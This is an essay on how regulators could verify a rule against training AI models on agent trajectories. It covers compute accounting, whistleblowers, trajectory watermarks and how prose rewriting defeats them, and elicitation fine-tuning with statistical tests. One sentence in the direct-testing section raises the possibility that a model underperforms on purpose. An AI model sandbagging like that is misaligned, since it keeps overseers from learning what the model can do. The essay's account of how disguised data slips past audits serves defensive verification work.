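Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes about six. Suppose a developer rewrites trajectories into 10 billion tokens of prose using a model with 30 billion parameters. This takes about

2 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

Training a 14-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, as Peng and colleagues did, takes about

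6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations

The rewriting therefore uses about 18 per cent as much computation as the training, not counting the agent runs that produced the trajectories. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Rewriting work | Operations | Compared with the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens written by a model with 30 billion parameters | 6 × 10²⁰ | 18% |
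| The same, also counting 10 billion tokens of trajectories that the model reads | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 36% |
| 10 billion tokens written by a model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8% |
| 1,866 documents of 4,096 tokens, written by a model with 30 billion parameters | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.01% |

An auditor might notice the first two cases at a small company with one group of chips, but even these would be tiny at a large AI company. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, one chip could do the first job in about 17 days, and 1,000 chips could do it in 25 minutes. A company that serves millions of customers might run similar models on the same chips all day, so the auditor might not be able to tell the rewriting from normal requests. The developer could also buy the rewriting from another company, and the auditor would then need invoices rather than a count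 of chip use.

Compute accounting is better for checking large claims than for finding a few disguised documents. If a developer's records attribute 10 billion tokens of text to a particular model, that model must have run for about as long as it takes to generate them. If the records attribute the text to people but the machines spent a long, unexplained period generating text, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

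Weight snapshots could add evidence about undeclared training. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would occasionally save part of the model in their memory, or a hash of it, signed to show that the record is genuine. An auditor could then check whether the training transcript accounts for these snapshots. They trace the idea to Shavit's proposal, rate its feasibility as medium and estimate it is one to five years away.

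### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how governments could combine checks of this kind. They divide the problem into confirming that declared uses of AI chips were as described and confirming that no large undeclared uses exist. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

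- security features inside AI chips that log their activity
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that help estimate how much work the chips are doing
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. But much of the technology for the first three doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation.

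The proposal covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The rewriting in the example above takes far less computation, and so does fine-tuning on 1,866 trajectories. To enforce a rule that a developer can break with so little computation, an auditor might have to check nearly every document and every small job, which may not be feasible. A tool-only rule would therefore be harder to verify than a limit on the size of training runs, even if all six layers worked.

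Whistleblowers may know facts that no test of the declared data reveals. Disguising trajectories requires people to run the agents, convert the trajectories and write the false records, and any of them could tell the auditor where a dataset came from. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A large data-production team would be hard to keep quiet, but three trusted engineers might be enough to rewrite a few thousand episodes. An auditor could also interview people separately about how they made a dataset and compare their answers with its provenance records.

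### Watermarks in agents' actions

A watermark could provide evidence of where training data came from even if the developer's records are false. The company that supplies an agent builds a hidden pattern into its behaviour and keeps the key needed to detect it. If another developer trained on the agent's trajectories, the pattern might still be detectable in the training data.

*Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts two marks in each trajectory. For the first, when several actions are reasonable, a secret key helps determine which one the agent takes, without changing how often it takes each action overall. In the bug-fix episode, the key might determine whether the agent runs the tests or reads the source file first. The second mark is the number of records after each action, which the system controls by sometimes adding a harmless extra record.

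Each mark survives a different kind of change to the log. The pattern of choices depends on nearby content, so a detector can find it again after a gap. In the researchers' tests, it was still detectable after they deleted 70 per cent of the steps. The pattern of record counts depends only on position, so it stayed the same however heavily a language model rewrote the contents. Marked agents completed as many tasks as unmarked ones.

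This protection against rewriting depends on the sequence of records staying in place, so it probably wouldn't extend to a trajectory rewritten as prose. A story has no records to count, and its new wording would disrupt the key for the pattern of choices. A compiled example that leaves out the agent's actions would lose that pattern too. The pattern might survive the removal of the environment's replies, since it can still be detected after many deletions. Pieces of a split episode could also keep it, but short pieces contain few choices. Tasks in one of Gao and colleagues' benchmarks had only about 1.4 usable decisions on average, so a detector would have to combine evidence from many tasks.

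A developer that runs its own agents controls whether they have a watermark, so a regulator would have to require one and check that it works. Watermarks would be more useful against a developer that secretly trained on the output of another company's agent.

Some watermarks are designed to carry over from the data to the model trained on it. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier method that favours particular choices among equivalent sequences of tool calls, so that a model trained to imitate the agent inherits the preference. The extra actions that *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* adds also tend to reappear in a model trained on the data. If such a pattern survived the disguise, an auditor could look for it by giving the trained model tools and watching which actions it chose. However, a model trained only on prose or compiled questions may never have seen the marked actions, so the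 absence of a mark wouldn't show that the developer had used no trajectories.

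## Testing the trained model for agentic skill

Disguised data is useful to a developer only if a model learns agentic skill from it. An auditor can therefore test the finished model for that skill without recognising any of the disguised documents. The test also works if the developer handed over the wrong dataset.

An auditor can test a trained model for agentic skill in two ways. In a direct test, the auditor gives the model tools and tasks and counts how many tasks it completes. In elicitation fine-tuning, the auditor first gives the model a short, fixed round of agent training, then compares it with a reference model that received the same training but had previously learned only from data known to be clean. No published work appears to have used either test to look for disguised data. The closest experiments added undisguised trajectories to mid-training, and the tests would probably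 work no better on disguised ones.

### What a direct test can miss

For the bug-fix episode, a direct test would connect the model to a terminal, set the task and check whether all four tests pass. Success is good evidence of agentic skill. Failure is weaker evidence that the skill is missing, because a model that understands the fault may still write its commands in the wrong format. Such mistakes are especially likely after mid-training, when a model has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Agent training mostly removed them in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. A model might also underperform deliberately, so a low score alone should never clear a developer.

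In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the original Qwen2.5-72B with versions taken after each of three stages of training in software repair. They fine-tuned each version on varying numbers of agent trajectories, from 0 to 5,016. With no agent training, the version that had only been through mid-training did worse than the two later versions, but after 200 trajectories it had caught up with them. Testing the mid-trained model without fine-tuning would therefore have underrated it, even though its skill took very little training to bring out.

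One attempt per task can also hide skill that a model has but uses unreliably. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 56 per cent when p = 0.05 and 15 per cent when p = 0.01. The gap therefore grows from four percentage points on one attempt to 41 over 16.

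Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already succeeds some of the time, so an auditor who counts the tasks a model solves at least once in several attempts gets a better idea of what such training could later make reliable. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) compares two mid-training recipes for a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. One recipe added synthetic agent trajectories, some made from ordinary text and others from small programs that the developers could run to check each step. The developers added them because a model unfamiliar with agent work explores inefficiently during reinforcement learning. The model trained with this recipe solved more tasks within a given number of attempts on τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses tools while helping a simulated customer.

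### Comparing models after the same agent training

If E is the fixed round of agent training and S is the score on a benchmark, the comparison between the developer's model M and the reference model R is

G = S(E(M)) − S(E(R))

Both models receive the same agent training, so G measures the difference that was already there or that made one of them learn faster.

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, used almost this design to develop the open Nemotron mid-training recipe. Their mid-training text was mostly software repositories and pull requests (proposed code changes with their discussion). About 10 per cent was agent trajectories and 20 per cent was text from pre-training. They mid-trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this mixture, and another copy without the trajectories. They then gave both copies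 and the original model the same SFT on agent data, in a short version of 33 billion tokens and a full version of 100 billion.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on one attempt. SWE-bench Multilingual is a set of software repairs in several programming languages.

| Mid-training | Verified, short SFT | Verified, full SFT | Multilingual, short SFT | Multilingual, full SFT | Terminal-Bench, short SFT | Terminal-Bench, full SFT |
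|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 59.7 | 48.6 | 55.9 | 22.1 | 22.9 |
| Without trajectories | 56.1 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 57.1 | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| With trajectories | 57.9 | 63.5 | 56.8 | 59.6 | 20.1 | 25.1 |

After short SFT, the trajectories made a difference of 8.4 points on SWE-bench Multilingual but only 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. After full SFT, the differences were 2.5 points on Multilingual and 3.0 on Verified. An auditor therefore can't rely on one benchmark, or assume that longer training reveals more.

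The same was true of a larger model with 120 billion parameters. After 280 billion tokens of mid-training and short SFT, it scored 12.4 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 6.4 for the model without mid-training. Full SFT reduced the difference from 6.0 points to 4.0. An audit that used only SWE-bench Pro would have missed this advantage, because the two models were level on it after short SFT and the mid-trained one was 2.1 points behind after full SFT.

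The choice of harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, mattered even more. Singhal and colleagues tested the 30-billion-parameter models on SWE-bench Verified with six harnesses after full SFT. The average score was 48.1 without mid-training, 49.9 after mid-training without trajectories and 59.8 after mid-training with them. The trajectories added only three points in the harness used for the table, but 15 in Codex. A model with broad agentic skill should cope better with an unfamiliar harness, so an auditor should use several, including some that don't appear in the elicitation data.

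*Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a similar comparison on a much smaller model, with about 2 billion parameters. The model's last stage of mid-training used 340 billion tokens, about 60 per cent of them agent trajectories. The developers gave the same later training to models with and without this stage.

| Benchmark | Without agentic mid-training | With agentic mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, general assistance | 31.1 | 33.9 |
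| xbench, web research | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| EnConda-Bench, setting up software | 19.8 | 21.5 |
| BFCL V3, tool calls | 59.3 | 58.0 |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Most of the gains are small, and the score on tool calls fell slightly. An auditor who tested only whether a model could write tool calls, the most recognisable part of a trajectory, would have missed the improvement in software repair.

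### Testing a model before fine-tuning

Elicitation fine-tuning would be unnecessary if a simple test of the base model gave the same answer. Youtu-LLM's developers used APTBench, which turns agent work into questions that a base model can answer, such as which step should come next. The average score rose by more than six percentage points over the 340 billion tokens, a relative improvement of 13.7 per cent, with much of the gain in the first 34 billion. After later training, the average relative improvement on the six benchmarks was similar, at 14.4 per cent. But the changes on individual benchmarks ranged from a fall of 2.2 per cent to a rise of 42.7 per cent, so the averages may agree partly by luck.

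Singhal and colleagues found such tests less useful. In one of their tests, a model has to work out the final contents of a file from its edit history. The original model got none exactly right, and the model with 500 billion tokens of mid-training got 26.8 per cent. Most of this gain came from ordinary records of code changes. In a separate experiment with 10 billion tokens, using such records for half of the mixture raised the score from 1.3 to 29.8 per cent. Scores on these tests rose with mid-training, but they didn't track the results after SFT closely enough to guide decisions about the training recipe. An auditor could use the tests to choose which models to examine, but would still need to fine-tune those models.

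Fine-tuning is affordable for a well-funded auditor. The short SFT on the larger Nemotron model, which uses 12 billion parameters per token, takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate, which a hundred chips at the speed assumed earlier could do in less than a day. The Kimi-Dev experiment's full set of 5,016 trajectories contains about 400 million tokens. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on it takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or five days on one chip.

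The auditor should try several amounts of elicitation data, because a single amount can mislead. One of the four models in the Kimi-Dev experiment did markedly worse at 200 trajectories, possibly because it had memorised them. Plotting scores against the amount of data also shows how many trajectories each model needs to reach a given score, which is useful when both models eventually perform similarly.

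### Agentic skill from permitted training

A large G shows that the developer's model learned something the reference did not, but strong training in coding or reasoning might have the same effect as disguised trajectories.

The Nemotron results are fairly reassuring. Mid-training on repositories and pull requests alone added less than a point on SWE-bench Verified in the main harness and an average of 1.8 points across all six harnesses. The largest gain in any one harness was 4.7 points. But all the models had long SFT on agent data, so the experiment could have missed skill that would show only after much less agent training.

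Reasoning also seems to be a poor substitute for agent data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a checkpoint trained on difficult mathematics and programming without any tool use. After the same agent training, the checkpoint did substantially worse than a Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks. Adding trajectories during pre-training closed much of the gap, and the new model matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, and Qwen was not a clean reference because it differed in much more than its exposure to tool use. The paper also compares reinforcement learning on models pre-trained with and without agent data, after the same initial agent training. The model with agent data trained more stably and reached a higher level of performance.

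Kimi-Dev gives more reason for doubt. Its developers trained it to repair software in separate, single-turn steps. In one step the model identifies the faulty file, in another it receives the file and corrects it, and in others it writes a test. An ordinary program orders the steps, so the model never has to decide what to do next. A tool-only rule would presumably allow this training. Yet after all three training stages, the model needed only 100 agent trajectories to match the best single-attempt score that the original Qwen model reached with 5,016.

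But Kimi-Dev's training did include agent data. Of the roughly 150 billion tokens in its mid-training, about 80 billion came from synthetic text with "reasoning and agentic interaction patterns", repeated four times. The two later stages used single-turn work, but the mid-trained model had caught up with the models from those stages by 200 trajectories. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from text that a tool-only rule would forbid. Repeating the comparison without that text would help test this.

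Yang and colleagues also checked when in an episode the advantage of training on all 5,016 trajectories appeared. They counted the problems each model had solved when it first finished its correction, before it reran the tests. Over three runs of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the original model had solved 484 at that point and the fully trained model 605. By the end of the episodes, these totals had risen by 94 and 113, to 578 and 718. The trained model therefore had 121 of its 140 extra successes before it saw any test results for its correction. Better code repair could explain most of them, but the model had also explored the software by then, so better exploration could have contributed.

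An auditor could use a similar breakdown to interpret G. Suppose two models write equally good corrections when given the faulty file, but one is much better at finding the file and recovering from a failed first attempt. Ordinary coding practice would poorly explain that difference.

Permitted and forbidden training may sometimes be hard to tell apart. Youtu-LLM's 200 billion tokens of "trajectories" include 20 billion tokens of mathematical solutions and 25 billion tokens of reasoning that the developers reorganised under headings such as plan, action and reflection. The developers report that the reorganised reasoning improved the model's results on agent benchmarks, although it contained no observations from a terminal or website. If a regulator allowed such text, a developer could honestly attribute some of its model's agentic skill to permitted data.

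### What the reference model must match

The reference model should have the same size and design as the developer's model and should have trained on the same number of tokens. Youtu-LLM's comparison doesn't seem to match token counts, because the model without agentic mid-training skipped a 340-billion-token stage. TrajLong's gains after SFT have the same weakness. The Nemotron comparison with and without trajectories is better, since both models had 100 billion tokens of mid-training.

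The general data must match too, particularly the amount of code, reasoning and long documents. AliceAI's final training stage, for example, combined reasoning with tool use and raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.0 to 54.2 after identical agent training. An auditor whose reference lacked the whole stage might attribute all 23 points to forbidden data, though some probably came from reasoning.

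Training on long documents can by itself affect agent scores, because an agent fails if its history no longer fits in the context window. On SWE-bench Pro, the Nemotron model exceeded its context window in 4.1 per cent of attempts without mid-training and in 0.6 per cent after 500 billion tokens of mid-training.

The auditor may find it most practical to build a reference from a checkpoint that the developer saved before the suspicious stage. The auditor would repeat that stage with the same data but replace the suspect documents with ordinary text on the same subjects. If the auditor has already confirmed the checkpoint and the declared data by replay, the two runs would differ only in those documents.

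Unfortunately, this requires the auditor to decide which documents are suspect, and testing the model was attractive mainly because nobody had to recognise disguised text. Provenance records could help, because the auditor could keep every document with a verified origin and replace all the others, whatever they looked like. The comparison would then show the combined effect of the unverified documents, some of which might not be disguised. Repeating 280 billion tokens of mid-training on the larger Nemotron model would also take more than eight times as much computation as the short SFT.

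Small reference models would take less compute to train but might lead to the wrong conclusion. After full SFT, the smaller Nemotron model scored 7.0 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual with 500 billion tokens of mid-training than without it, while the larger one scored 1.1 points lower with 280 billion. If disguised documents were spread throughout pre-training, no clean checkpoint would exist to start from, so a full-size reference model would have to be trained from scratch.

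### How much difference counts as evidence

Two models trained on the same data can get different scores by chance. Singhal and colleagues put this variation at about one point on SWE-bench Verified and two on DeepSWE for their larger model, and they caution that their comparisons are single runs. An auditor could measure it by training n reference models with the same data in different orders. If their scores have mean m and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

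t = ( S(E(M)) − m ) / ( s · √(1 + 1/n) )

Suppose five reference models average 60.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the developer's model scores 63.8. Then t is about 3.5. If scores follow a normal distribution, another clean model trained in the same way would score this high only about once in 80 times.

This rules out chance fairly well, but not a difference in permitted data, so the auditor also needs to know how much scores can differ between clean models from different developers. No published study appears to have measured this, and the Nemotron figures are only a rough guide. A threshold of five points, averaged over several harnesses, would have separated the 1.8-point gain without trajectories from the 11.6-point gain with them. But Youtu-LLM improved by more than five points on only one of its six benchmarks, and disguised trajectories might have a smaller effect than undisguised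 ones.

Even with a good threshold, many of the flagged developers would be innocent if violations were rare. Suppose 5 per cent of developers use disguised data, and the test flags 60 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the others. By the precision formula used for text detectors, only about 39 per cent of the flagged developers would have broken the rule. A flag would therefore justify demanding provenance records and interviewing staff, but not a penalty.

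### Limiting capability or limiting data

These difficulties arise because the rule forbids a kind of training, while the test measures what a model can do. A regulator could instead forbid models that exceed a set level of agentic skill, however they acquired it. The auditor would no longer have to trace the skill to particular training documents. The rule would also cover skill gained through reinforcement learning, through training on another model's probabilities, or from a model that the developer bought.

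A rule on training data has practical advantages over a test of the trained model. A developer knows before training starts what data it may use, and an auditor can intervene before the model exists. The result of a capability test depends on how well the auditor brings out the skill, so a model might pass this year and fail next year because someone has written a better harness. If the developer has published the weights by then, nobody can recall them.

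The hardest decision for a capability rule is whether to test before or after elicitation. Nemotron's pre-training data contained almost no agent episodes, yet the 30-billion-parameter model without mid-training solved 59.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after full SFT on agent data. A 50 per cent limit applied after such training would forbid this model, even though its developer had kept almost all trajectories out of the pre-training data. If the limit applied only before agent training, the model would probably be allowed, and a customer could then turn it into a capable agent.

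A relative limit, based on the difference from a clean reference, would avoid penalising general ability, but it would permit more agentic skill every year as clean models improved. An absolute limit would stay fixed, but good coding tools would eventually exceed it. The benchmark would also need to test agent work specifically. Kimi-Dev solved 60.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified as a single-turn tool that chose among 40 candidate fixes with the help of 40 tests. As an agent with one attempt, it solved 48.6 per cent. A limit on software repair in general would therefore have restricted the tool more than the agent.

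If the rule is meant to keep capable agents out of use, an absolute limit on agentic skill, measured after a modest, published round of elicitation, works better than a rule on data. The limit would forbid some useful tools, and the regulator would have to accept that openly. A rule on data makes more sense if the aim is to slow developers who are deliberately building agents, since it restricts what they do and leaves general models alone. Under that rule, elicitation fine-tuning would help auditors choose which developers to investigate.
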